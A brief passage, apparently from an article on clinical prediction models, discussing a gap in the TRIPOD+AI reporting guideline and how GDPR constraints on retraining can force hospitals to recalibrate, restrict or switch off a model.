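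Butler and colleagues find a similar gap in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report how they defined and chose a model's inputs, but it doesn't specify how to reason about those choices. They could record their reasoning in a graph with shift nodes. Butler and colleagues add that privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, can rule out retraining on new patients' records, since a retrained model might memorise personal information. A hospital that can't retrain its model may have to recalibrate its measurements, restrict where it uses the model, or switch it off.
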